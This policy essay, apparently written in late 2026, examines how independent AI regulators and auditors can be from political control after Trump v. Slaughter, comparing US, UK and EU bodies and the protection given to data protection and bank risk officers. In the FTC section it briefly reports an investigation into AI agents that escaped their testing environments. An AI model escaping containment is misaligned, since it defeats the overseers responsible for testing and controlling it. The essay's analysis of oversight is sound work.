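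Voting rules are the most promising way to restrain a commission that has power. The Congressional Research Service lists two that Congress could use, and notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies act. A quorum rule stops a commission from acting when too few members are present. A supermajority rule requires more than a bare majority of votes, which on a politically balanced commission means at least one vote from the minority party.

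These rules would work only if Congress sets the required majority as a share of all seats, including empty ones. Suppose the AI commission has five seats, three of them held by the President's party, and needs four votes to act. The majority then needs one vote from the other side. If the President dismisses both minority members, the remaining three cannot act. But if the law requires four-fifths of the members *in office*, those three can act on their own.

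Even then, a supermajority rule protects only against a President who wants to use the commission. A President who prefers no regulation could dismiss two members and leave the commission unable to act. If the law requires a licence before a model is released, new releases would stop, and the industry would press the President to fill the seats or Congress to repeal the law. If the law lets developers release a model unless the commission objects, the result would amount to deregulation. A supermajority rule therefore suits a law that requires approval in advance, but that combination could also block a model that everyone agrees is safe and stop the commission from responding quickly to a dangerous one.

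Modeling an AI regulator on the Federal Reserve is the weakest way to protect its officials from removal. The Fed's protection depends on a line of institutions that goes back to the founding, and AI regulation has no such history. In her dissent, Justice Sotomayor reasonably asked why only monetary policy should benefit from the founders' fear of political interference, but a dissent is not binding law.

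Congress might try to avoid the problem by giving the AI powers to the Federal Reserve. Jones Day points out that the Court has not settled how much executive power the bank may use while its governors keep their removal protection. Because licensing AI models would have nothing to do with monetary policy, it could give a future President an argument for ending that protection altogether. That is a large risk to take for a regulator whose staff would have to learn the subject from the beginning.

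### Could private auditors take the agency's place?

Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown, concludes from *Slaughter* that the government should license private organisations to examine AI developers. Officials would set standards and issue the licences, and the private bodies would do the testing and auditing. Supporters had already argued that such bodies could pay more for scarce experts and adapt faster than an agency. After *Slaughter*, they would also have the advantage that the President cannot fire their heads, who are not federal officers. The government would influence auditors mainly when it granted or reviewed their licences, and the law could require a formal process before it ended a licence.

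Two events of 2026 make this distance look more valuable. In February, Anthropic refused contract terms that the Defense Department wanted, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for foreign entities. A federal court blocked the move. In June, three days after Anthropic launched its most capable models, the Commerce Secretary ordered it to cut off access for all foreign nationals, which in practice forced it to withdraw the models for everyone. Anthropic said the order gave no details of the security concern. Wilf-Townsend accepts that the government had reasons to worry about cyberattacks, but outsiders had to judge the order from undisclosed government evidence and the company's self-interested reply. Test results from an independent auditor would have given them better evidence.

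The argument also applies for people who want strict regulation. A later President might favour a developer instead of punishing it, especially if a few companies come to dominate the industry and have close ties to the government. Auditors with long licences could keep reporting that developer's failures.

Andrew Freedman makes a similar argument in *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one*. He runs Fathom, a nonprofit that advocates independent verification of AI systems, so he is promoting his own organisation's policy. He argues that legal protection was always partly an illusion, because commissioners had reasons to please a President even when they were hard to dismiss. He would have competing private verifiers measure a model's dangers and report to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), while elected and accountable officials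 set the limits and penalties.

The most familiar objection is that checkers have a reason to be lenient if developers choose and pay them. Wilf-Townsend acknowledges this and cites a study by Esther Duflo and colleagues in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors chosen and paid by factories systematically underreported pollution. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them fixed fees from a common pool and checked their work, the reports became more accurate and pollution fell. Credit rating agencies operated without such rules, and their generous ratings contributed to the financial crisis of 2008.

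The Gujarat remedy could work for AI, although AI would have far fewer auditors and developers, and they would know one another well. The remedy also undermines Freedman's faith in competition, because verifiers that compete for developers' business may do so by being easy to satisfy unless someone else assigns the work. Whoever assigns it would have to run the pool, set the fees and check the results, and the obvious candidate is a government agency.

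The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the President would still control the body that issues the licences. CAISI's leadership answers to the Commerce Secretary, and the White House has already dropped one CAISI director over past work for Anthropic. A President who disliked an auditor's findings could have officials refuse to renew its licence, approve more lenient competitors or rewrite the standards. Freedman says a verifier that loses its independence would lose its accreditation, but under his plan the people judging that would not be independent themselves.

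Wilf-Townsend's formal process is the best reply. An auditor with a ten-year licence that officials could withdraw only after a hearing would be harder to remove than an FTC commissioner is now. *Slaughter* does not prevent this, because it concerns officers who use the President's power, not private licence holders. Federal law already requires agencies to give most licence holders notice and a chance to comply before withdrawing a licence. But it makes an exception for public safety, which officials would surely invoke for AI, so Congress would have to write a narrower exception.

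The more power private auditors have, the more legally vulnerable the scheme becomes. If no developer could release a model without an auditor's approval, a developer could argue that Congress had handed government power to a private company. Wilf-Townsend sees signs that the Supreme Court may revive limits on such delegation. Freedman would avoid the problem by leaving every binding decision to the government, but officials could then ignore the auditors. A reader commenting on his article asks what would make an administration respect a measurement it dislikes, and doubts that Commerce would have waited for the verifiers in June.

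Nothing in either proposal would force it to. Private auditors can protect the evidence about a model better than they can protect the decision about its release. The most useful rule for protecting that evidence would require auditors to publish their results when they send them to the government, with a narrow exception for details that would help someone carry out an attack. Wilf-Townsend concedes that a badly designed system of private auditors could easily be worse than a well-structured public agency, even one whose head the President can dismiss.

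## How independent are the public bodies that oversee AI today?

Government bodies created specifically to oversee advanced AI have little legal protection from the politicians above them. The enforcers with the most protection are elected state attorneys general in the United States and data protection authorities in the European Union, and AI is one of their many jobs.

The table compares them as of December 2026. The last row shows the EU's data protection authorities, as a benchmark.

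| Body | Who appoints the head | Who can remove the head | Who sets the budget | Reports to | What it can publish or forbid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US centre that tests frontier models | Commerce Department | The administration, at will in practice | Congress, after a White House request | Commerce Department; informally the White House | No known duty to publish test results; cannot forbid anything |
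| US Super Intelligence Force | President | President, at will | Has no budget | President and his chief of staff | Can recommend; has no legal powers |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | President, with the Senate's consent | President, at will since *Slaughter* | Congress, after a White House request | Congress | Can publish studies, sue companies and act against unfair or deceptive practices |
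| Attorneys general of California and New York | Voters | Legislature, by impeachment; in California also voters, by recall | Legislature and governor | Voters | Can sue developers for fines |
| New York's AI office, in the Department of Financial Services | Governor appoints the department's head, with the state senate's consent | Governor | Legislature and governor | Head of the department | Publishes annual reports |
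| California Office of Emergency Services | Governor, with the state senate's consent | Governor, at will | Legislature and governor | Governor and legislature | Publishes anonymised incident summaries; cannot fine |
| UK AI Security Institute | Science and technology department | The department, under civil service rules | The department | Secretary of State | Publishes research; cannot forbid anything |
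| EU AI Office | European Commission | Commission, under staff rules | EU budget, within the Commission's share | Commission | The Commission can fine developers and restrict models |
| National authorities under the EU AI Act | National law decides | National law decides | National government and parliament | National law decides | Can order unsafe AI systems off the market |
| EU data protection authorities | Parliament, government, head of state or an independent body | Only for serious misconduct or loss of the qualifications for the job | National parliament, as a separate public budget | Parliament and government, by public annual report | Can ban data processing and fine |

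### The US testing centre and the task force

The federal body that tests frontier models began under Joe Biden as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and has since renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. Congress has funded it but has not yet established it by statute, so the administration is largely free to reorganise it.

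CAISI's leadership has been unstable. After the administration dropped Collin Burns in April 2026, Chris Fall ran the centre for three months and then resigned. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting head. He still held both jobs in November.

By August the centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Nobody has shown that an official suppressed an unwelcome result, and the centre may have fallen behind because it is small and keeps losing its directors. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right. Inspectors general, by contrast, are required by law to issue semiannual reports.

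Two former officials told the same reporter, on condition of anonymity, that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This changes less in law than it seems, because the Commerce Secretary already works for the President, but it could matter more in practice. A White House aide who sees a draft before the Commerce Department does can ask for changes without creating an official record that Congress could request.

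A bill in Congress would make the centre more secure. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that it would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, double the maximum the centre could receive in 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the bill, called that amount "insufficient". He proposed one amendment for $100 million and another to remove the bill's cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire, but withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. The centre's current budget is about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

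A statute would make the centre harder to close, but even if it authorised funding, Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. The centre's findings would need separate protection, most importantly a duty to publish them by a deadline. Congress could also try to protect the director from being removed without cause, which may still be permissible for some inferior officers.

The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026, is a committee of officials who already have other jobs. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. The other members are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office. ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie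 Wiles. It has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026).

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to do its work, which would end in mid-February 2027. It asked the President's science advisers for a report on three subjects:

- cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure
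- biosecurity and technology with both civilian and military uses
- control of AI models and accountability for them

The White House AI task force is hardly a watchdog, since one of its purposes is to stop the government from regulating too much, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). It has still obtained some commitments from the industry. In September, six companies signed a one-page safety accord with Trump that contained no deadlines or penalties. By December, they had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026). But the companies do the hiring, and the accord gives the government no way to punish a company that picks a lenient auditor or misses the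 hiring deadline.

### The FTC and its AI policy statement

The FTC can do far more to an AI company than either of those bodies. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and the commission can investigate and sue companies that use them. The ban covers a developer that lies about a model's safety. It applies less clearly to a developer that releases a dangerous model and tells the truth about it, although the commission could try to argue that the release was unfair.

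Ferguson's two roles show how little now separates the commission from the White House. He has opened an FTC investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments. He also sits on a task force that coordinates with AI companies and reports to the President, and Stan notes that he was in the room when OpenAI and Anthropic signed the accord. There is no evidence that he has gone easy on the companies. But a President could press the FTC chairman to go easy on a developer, or to pursue one the President is angry with, and could fire him the same day if he refused.

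In the days after *Slaughter*, the FTC released a policy statement on AI. Its most contentious claim, Branch (2026) reports in *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*, is that Section 5 may override certain state AI laws even though "the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law". This is implied preemption, in which a federal law overrides a state law without explicit instruction from Congress, for example because a company cannot obey both. The FTC's version would apply if a state law interfered with the federal rules on consumer protection.

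Branch sees the statement as one of the first visible effects of *Slaughter*, because commissioners who can lose their jobs at any time have reason to adopt the President's priorities. The timing makes this doubtful. In an executive order of December 2025, six months before the ruling, Trump had told the FTC chairman to issue such a statement. By then both Democratic commissioners were out of office. The statement is good evidence that the President was directing the commission, but not that the final ruling led to the statement.

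The legal theory for pre-emption is weak. Courts normally presume that Congress did not mean to displace state laws on health, safety and fraud, and the Supreme Court requires a "clear and manifest" purpose to find otherwise. It held in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) that agencies have "no special authority to pronounce on pre-emption" unless Congress grants it. Branch also cites a section of the FTC Act under which the act's remedies add to state remedies rather than replace them. The FTC's rule on the sale of business opportunities also leaves equally strict or stricter state laws in force.

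The theory would fit best if a state ordered a developer to make its model give misleading answers. It fits badly with laws that require a company to publish a safety plan or report an accident, as the main state laws on frontier AI mostly do. A policy statement also does not bind the courts, and this one may not be final, since Branch calls it "proposed" at one point. The statement could still discourage a state with few lawyers from bringing a case.

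### Why *Slaughter* does not bind the states

*Slaughter* concerns the President's powers under Article II of the US Constitution, not governors' powers. The Supreme Court has long held that the federal separation of powers does not bind the states, so each state's constitution determines who can dismiss its officials.

Many state constitutions divide executive power. California, New York and Illinois each separately elect an attorney general whom the governor cannot dismiss. The Illinois constitution lets the governor remove gubernatorial appointees for "incompetence, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", which is close to the clause the Supreme Court struck down for the FTC. In 2005 California's highest court upheld a coastal commission whose members were mostly chosen by the legislature, partly because the state does not have a single head of the executive as the federal government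 does. State judges interpreting their own constitutions may find Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning persuasive, but they do not have to follow it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, divides oversight between two offices. Developers report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. From 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary of the incidents without naming the companies. The summary will give the public some idea of how often incidents happen, but it won't help anyone judge whether the office responded well to a particular one.

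New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, divides responsibilities similarly. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will assess large developers and report each year, while the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An auditor with access to the company could give the state evidence that the company's own reports leave out.

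In both California and New York, the officials who receive the technical information work for the governor and have no special protection from removal. The attorney general is much harder to remove but knows only what those officials, the companies or whistleblowers pass on. A governor who wanted to protect a large local employer could not directly stop a lawsuit, but could appoint an undemanding head of the office that collects the evidence. Requiring that office to send every incident report to the attorney general would solve most of this problem.

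Elections also put pressure on attorneys general. One who plans to run for governor may want a famous company as an opponent, or its executives as donors. The legislature and the governor also control the attorney general's budget. The fines are small, too. Both laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of any large developer's annual revenue. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

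### What federal preemption could do

Congress can override state AI laws because a valid federal statute takes precedence over conflicting state law, but the FTC probably cannot override them itself. Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would give the federal testing centre a legal footing and preempt many state AI laws, according to Roll Call. It would also include provisions on the safety of frontier models.

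Supporters of preemption argue that a model goes on sale everywhere at once, and that 50 sets of rules cost developers money without making anyone safer. This is a fair argument for a single set of rules, but a weaker one for a single enforcer. If the bill displaced the state laws, state attorneys general would lose their power to enforce them, and enforcement would pass to officials whom the President can dismiss. Even a federal law stricter than California's could be weaker in practice if the President did not want it enforced.

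Congress could avoid this by setting national rules and letting state attorneys general enforce them alongside a federal agency, as it did for children's online privacy in 1998. Developers would then face a single standard, enforced by several bodies. The arrangement carries some legal risk after *Slaughter*. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court objected to a law that forced local officers to carry out a federal programme, partly because it bypassed the President. But the arrangement would probably survive, because attorneys general would choose whether to sue rather than be forced to, and they already enforce several federal consumer laws.

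### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute has far more money than its American counterpart but no firmer legal basis. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no Act of Parliament establishes it or defines its duties. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily. It can publish its findings, but it cannot require access to a model or block a release.

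The institute's staff have the ordinary protections of British civil servants. The law requires the government to appoint them on merit, and they normally stay when ministers change. This makes a repeat of the Burns affair less likely, but it does not stop ministers from changing the institute's purpose. In February 2025 the government changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which ministers could do without a vote in Parliament.

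Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by early December 2026 the government had not introduced a bill. A private member's bill from Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, would have created an AI authority, but it has not become law. So Parliament has not decided how long the institute's head should serve, who could dismiss them, or whether the institute must publish results that a minister or a developer dislikes.

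### The EU AI Office and the national authorities

The EU AI Office has the strongest powers of any specialised AI body in the table, though it exercises them on behalf of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

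The EU's AI Office is a unit within one of the European Commission's departments, and the Commission can move its head to another post under the usual staff rules. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any government, which gives the office real independence from national ministers. But the office has no independence from the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States and wants European AI companies to grow. A panel of independent scientists can formally alert the office to a dangerous model, but the Commission decides whether to act.

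National authorities enforce most of the AI Act's other rules. Article 70 requires each member state to name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks AI systems on sale, and at least one notifying authority, which oversees the organisations that certify them. Both authorities must use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Member states must give them enough money, staff and expertise, and report to the Commission on those resources every two years.

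Article 70 of the EU AI Act does not set a minimum term for the head of an authority, limit the grounds for dismissal or forbid ministers to give instructions. Countries can therefore use quite different designs. Spain, for example, created a specialised AI agency attached to its digital ministry. A government could probably replace the head of such an agency after an election without clearly breaching Article 70.

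### "Complete independence" in data protection

EU law sets a much higher standard of independence for the authorities that enforce data protection rules. A 1995 directive required them to act with "complete independence", and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted those words strictly.

In *Commission v Germany* (C-518/07), decided in 2010, the Commission objected that German state governments supervised the authorities that checked private companies' use of data. Germany argued that an authority needed independence only from the companies it inspected, and that government supervision merely ensured that the authority obeyed the law. The Court's adviser, Advocate General Ján Mazák, recommended ruling for Germany.

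The judges disagreed, holding that "complete" independence rules out any outside influence, direct or indirect, including from the state. A government may have its own interest in a case, for instance because it works with the company or wants the data for its tax office. The risk of interference was enough for the Court, without proof that a minister had ever interfered, because an authority might adjust its decisions in advance to please its supervisors. The Court called this "prior compliance". An acting US inspector general who softens a report without being threatened is doing the same thing.

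Germany also objected that officials whom no minister supervises escape democratic control. The Court answered that parliament can choose an authority's leaders, define its powers by law and require it to report, and that judges can review its decisions. This is a good answer for a body that applies fairly detailed rules. It is less convincing for one that must decide how much risk from AI the public should accept, because a court can review only whether that decision was lawful.

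*Commission v Hungary* (C-288/12), decided in 2014, concerned the removal of Hungary's data protection commissioner, András Jóri. He began a six-year term in September 2008, but Hungary replaced his office with a new authority under its new constitution, ending his term on 31 December 2011, nearly three years early. The government argued that it had reorganised the institution, as any state was entitled to do.

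The Court accepted that a state may change the institution but held that it must let the supervisor finish the term unless a legal ground for removal applies. Otherwise, the threat of early removal would give every supervisor a reason to please the government. The ruling closes a loophole that most American removal rules leave open. A for-cause clause usually restricts dismissal, but a legislature can often remove the official anyway by abolishing the post.

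In this kind of case, the Court can declare that a state has broken EU law, but it cannot reinstate anyone. The state must then put things right, and if it does not, the Commission can return to the Court and ask for a fine. German states did end the supervision that the Court had condemned, but Jóri did not get his job back, and Attila Péterfalvi, the head of the new authority, stayed in office. The ruling in Jóri's case came about six months before his term would have ended. The US inspectors general who sued over their dismissals had a similar outcome.

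The EU has since written the protections into its General Data Protection Regulation. Heads of data protection authorities serve for at least four years, and a state can dismiss them only for serious misconduct or if they no longer meet the conditions for the job. The authorities choose their own staff and have separate public budgets.

### Does the AI Act demand as much?

Article 70 of the EU AI Act probably does not guarantee most AI authorities "complete" independence. It omits that word, and its wording is closer to the narrower independence that Germany defended before the EU Court of Justice in a case decided in 2010. A lawyer could reply that the Court took "independence" alone to mean freedom from instructions and pressure. That argument might stop a minister from dictating the result of an inspection, but it would be much harder to derive a fixed term or a list of grounds for dismissal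 from the article.

Article 74 of the Act supports this reading, because it requires stronger protection for authorities that check high-risk AI in law enforcement, border control, courts and elections. Member states must give this work to their data protection authorities, or to bodies that meet the same conditions, including the limits on dismissal. The legislators could therefore have required complete independence more widely, but did so only where the state itself is likely to be using the AI.

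The choice makes some sense, because the police should not be able to choose their own inspector. But the Court in the German case also reasoned that a government may want to protect a private company, and the choice does not address that risk. A country with one successful AI developer has an obvious reason to protect it.

### Should AI bodies stay close to ministers?

Being close to political leaders can help a young organisation. Britain built its institute quickly from inside the government, with a minister's backing and without waiting for legislation. Some people told ABC News that the American centre could likewise gain prominence, and perhaps money, by working more closely with Trump. An independent body without a minister's support can easily end up short of staff, even if its legal protection is strong.

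Speed also matters once a body is running. If a model turns out to help people attack power grids, someone may need to restrict it within hours, and a commission with hearings and a quorum is badly suited to that. But a minister can hold the emergency power while a separate body does the testing. The law could let the minister immediately issue an order lasting, say, 30 days, and require the testing body to publish its own assessment before the minister could extend it.

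AI testers also need secret information, such as what the intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers or which weapons designs a model must not reveal. Those agencies share such material more readily with people inside government, but an independent body can have the security clearance and secure premises that make access possible. Britain already gives some of its most sensitive secrets to an independent official, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of surveillance powers. The commissioner serves a three-year term, and the Prime Minister can remove them only if both Houses of Parliament agree, except on a few grounds such as bankruptcy or a prison sentence.

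The argument from democratic control is harder to answer, because deciding whether to hold back a useful model means weighing safety against economic growth and military advantage. Voters should be able to punish whoever makes that decision, but they have no similar interest in being able to change a test result. An elected minister could keep the decision on release while a protected official measured the danger and published the findings. Ministers would still have influence, because they would set the official's budget and choose questions for the official to study. Some findings would also be too dangerous to publish in full, so the official would need the right to brief a committee of security-cleared legislators on them without asking the minister first.

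## How do other industries protect safety and compliance officers inside companies?

Some industries already employ people whose job is to tell their own company that it is breaking the law or taking too much risk. European data protection officers are among the hardest to dismiss. A bank's chief risk officer has less job security but can bypass the chief executive and go to the board. Departing auditors often have to explain publicly why they left, and some aircraft engineers can withhold an approval that their employer needs. Banks with powerful risk officers did better in the 2007–2008 financial crisis, but the main studies did not test whether limits on dismissal made any difference.

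| Officer | Limit on dismissal | Who outside the company learns of it |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | Not for doing the job | The data protection authority learns that the company has a new officer, but not why |
| German data protection officer whose appointment is compulsory | Only for good cause | The same |
| Bank chief risk officer under the Basel principles | Any ground, but the board or its risk committee must approve | The public, and the bank's supervisor, who also hears the reasons |
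| Boeing employee who certifies aircraft for the US regulator | Not in retaliation for reporting safety violations | The regulator, if someone reports interference |
| Auditor of a UK listed company | Any ground, by a vote of shareholders, who can challenge a removal over an accounting disagreement | Shareholders and the public, from the auditor's own statement |

### The EU data protection officer

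The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and monitors whether they obey it. The duty covers public bodies, and companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data, such as health records, on a large scale. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor. The regulation's *Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* sets these terms:

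- The organisation must involve the officer in good time in every issue that concerns personal data.
- It must give the officer the necessary resources and access to the data.
- It may not instruct the officer on how to do the job.
- It may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job.
- The officer reports directly to the highest level of management.
- The officer may have other duties only if they do not create a conflict of interests.

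An officer who thinks a project is illegal can tell top management and consult the data protection authority, a regulator with strong protection of its own, but cannot veto the project. The authority can fine a company up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on officers. In 2022 Berlin's authority announced a €525,000 fine against an online retailer's subsidiary because the subsidiary's officer also managed two companies that processed data for it.

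The ban on dismissal depends on the employer's motive. A company may still dismiss an officer for theft, or because it is closing a department. A company that wants to punish an officer will rarely say so, so much depends on who has to prove the motive. *Three months’ protection indemnity for a dismissed DPO* (2025), a note from the Belgian law firm ALTIUS, describes a case in which a Brussels court put the burden on the employer, which could not show that the dismissal was unrelated to the officer's role. The court awarded three months' salary, which was all the officer had asked for but is a trivial sum for a large company.

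National rules on dismissing data protection officers differ. *Rainer Silbernagl v Universität Liechtenstein* (2025) came before the EFTA Court, which interprets EU rules for Liechtenstein, Norway and Iceland. The university had dismissed its officer, whose other job as a postdoctoral researcher it considered incompatible with the role, according to the Dutch government's case summary, ECER's *E-5/25*. The court held that a country may let employers dismiss an officer without good cause, as long as the reason is not the officer's work in that role. Poland has no rule of its own on such dismissals. Its data protection authority wants one because the GDPR's wording alone "raises great doubts of interpretation", according to UODO's *Rules on termination of employment with a DPO need to be clarified* (2026).

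### Germany's good-cause rule

German law restricts the employer's grounds as well as its motive. If the law requires a company to appoint an officer, the company may remove that person from the role, or end their employment, only for good cause. Good cause means facts so serious that nobody could reasonably expect the employer to keep the person even for the normal notice period. The limit on ending employment lasts for a year after the officer leaves the role, so a company cannot avoid it by removing the officer from the role first.

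The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered the rule in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). The German company Leistritz hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made her its data protection officer two weeks later. On 13 July it gave her notice, saying it would outsource both kinds of work. She was just short of the six months in the job after which Germany's general law on unfair dismissal would have protected her, so her case depended on the rule for officers. German courts held that the reorganisation was not good cause for dismissing her.

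The CJEU ruled that Germany may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does, because job security is largely a matter for national employment law. But a national rule may not force a company to keep an officer who lacks the necessary skills or does not do the job properly. *BAG follows ECJ ruling* (Niemann and Wypych) reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court then decided the case in the employee's favour. The court reasoned that a company with an unsuitable officer can usually solve the problem by taking away the role without ending the person's employment. An officer who knows they would at worst return to ordinary work can be more candid than one who risks losing an income.

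Niemann and Wypych, who advise businesses, say that a company wanting flexibility is safest appointing a temporary officer or hiring an outside contractor. Both options are legal but largely defeat the purpose of the rule, because the officer has to think about whether the company will renew the contract.

The CJEU's *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023) concerned the removal of a data protection officer over a conflict of interests. FC chaired the works council, which represents employees, at the chip maker X-FAB, and became the company's data protection officer in 2015. X-FAB removed him as officer in December 2017 at the request of the data protection authority in the state of Thuringia. He sued, and two German courts ruled for him. The CJEU held that Germany may require good cause for removing a data protection officer, as long as this doesn't keep an officer with a conflict in place.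 An officer has a conflict if another duty makes them decide why and how the company uses personal data, because they would then be reviewing their own decisions.

In *Betriebsratsvorsitzender als Datenschutzbeauftragter* (2023), the Federal Labour Court applied that test and held that the two roles were incompatible, so X-FAB had been entitled to remove him. The dispute had taken five and a half years, even though the regulator itself considered him unsuitable.

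The German government wants to require fewer companies to have a data protection officer, a role protected from dismissal. German law currently requires one wherever at least 20 people regularly process personal data by computer, a much wider duty than the GDPR's. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (2026), published on the legal blog de lege data, reports that a draft law from the interior ministry, dated 27 November 2026, would abolish this extra duty from 1 January 2028. Officers would keep their protection from dismissal only where EU law requires the appointment, and the draft has no transitional rule for people already in the job.

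The officers' professional association, BvD, objected to the plan a year earlier in its *Stellungnahme zur Streichung der DSB Benennung* (2025), arguing that companies would keep all their legal duties but lose the person who handles them. The association is defending its members' jobs, but its description of the law is right. If the draft passes, the good-cause rule will survive, but many officers will lose its protection. Hungary's data protection commissioner similarly lost his post when the state replaced his office.

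### What officers say about the job

The largest survey of these officers is the *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together. During a year of investigations, 25 authorities sent questionnaires to organisations and officers in the public and private sectors and received more than 17,000 replies (Kowalski, *EDPB Coordinated Enforcement Action*, 2024).

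Most officers said they had the skills they needed, their organisation usually consulted them, and nobody instructed them on how to do the job. The authorities also found that some officers had too little time or money, had other roles that conflicted with this one, or did not regularly report to top management. Some organisations had not appointed an officer although the law required it.

The favourable answers may be unreliable, because the authorities did not draw a random sample and organisations answering their own regulator have an obvious reason to describe themselves well. The survey also cannot show whether the legal protection works, because the GDPR protects every officer in the survey, leaving no unprotected group for comparison.

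### Bank chief risk officers

A bank's chief risk officer judges whether the bank is lending or trading too dangerously. The Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors from the main financial centres agree on common standards, has published principles for the role. BIS's summary, *Corporate Governance Principles for Banks*, says the officer should have enough stature, independence and resources, and direct access to the board. The board or its risk committee should approve the officer's appointment and dismissal. The full principles also say that the officer should not run any business that earns revenue.

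In its *Principles for Enhancing Corporate Governance* (2010), the Basel Committee advised that a bank that removes its chief risk officer should disclose this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. The principles do not bind banks directly, but national supervisors use them. EU law separately requires a bank to get its board's approval before removing its head of risk management.

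A bank's duty to discuss with its supervisor why a risk officer left resembles the notice-and-reasons rule for US inspectors general. The supervisor is a better audience than a legislature because it has a professional interest in the reasons and can inspect the bank or make it hold more capital the same month. But the explanation comes from the bank, and the principles do not guarantee that the supervisor also hears from the officer.

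Board approval protects the officer from a chief executive who acts alone, but it gives much less protection when the directors want the same profits as the chief executive.

### Did banks with stronger risk officers do better?

*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored risk management at about 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. The score reflected whether a company had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered the experience and activity of the board's risk committee. Companies with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, less exposure to extreme losses and better returns for shareholders.

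In *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012), Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid measured share returns and return on equity at up to 372 US banks during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did better than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive. More familiar signs of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or were associated with worse results. The finding about reporting lines is the more useful one for a legislator, because a law can set whom a risk officer reports to but cannot make a chief executive respect that officer.

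Neither study proves that the officers caused the better results. A cautious board may both promote its risk officer and avoid bad loans, many of which it would have avoided without the promotion. Ellul and Yerramilli compared each company with itself over time, which controls for differences that never change, such as a long tradition of careful lending, but not for a board that becomes more cautious and does both at once. The studies also measured officers' status and access, not how hard they were to dismiss.

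Having a risk officer may even encourage risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin followed 157 large banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that the banks expanded their use of new and complex derivatives after appointing a chief risk officer. They suggest that traders policed themselves less once someone else had that job, and that many of the officers saw their task as increasing returns. These results are compatible with the other two studies if the effect depends on the officer's authority rather than the job title.

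### HBOS and MF Global

Paul Moore was head of regulatory risk at HBOS, a large British bank, until its chief executive, James Crosby, dismissed him in November 2004. Moore later told a parliamentary committee that he had warned the board that the bank was growing too fast and that its sales culture was out of balance with its controls. By his account, HBOS replaced him with a sales manager who had never worked in risk. The bank described the dismissal as part of a reorganisation. It asked KPMG, its own auditor, to investigate his allegations, and KPMG did not support them.

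Moore sued under whistleblower law and accepted a settlement that kept him from speaking publicly. He told his story in February 2009, after HBOS had collapsed and Lloyds had taken it over with government support. Crosby was by then deputy chairman of the Financial Services Authority, the regulator that had supervised HBOS. He denied the allegations but resigned the next day.

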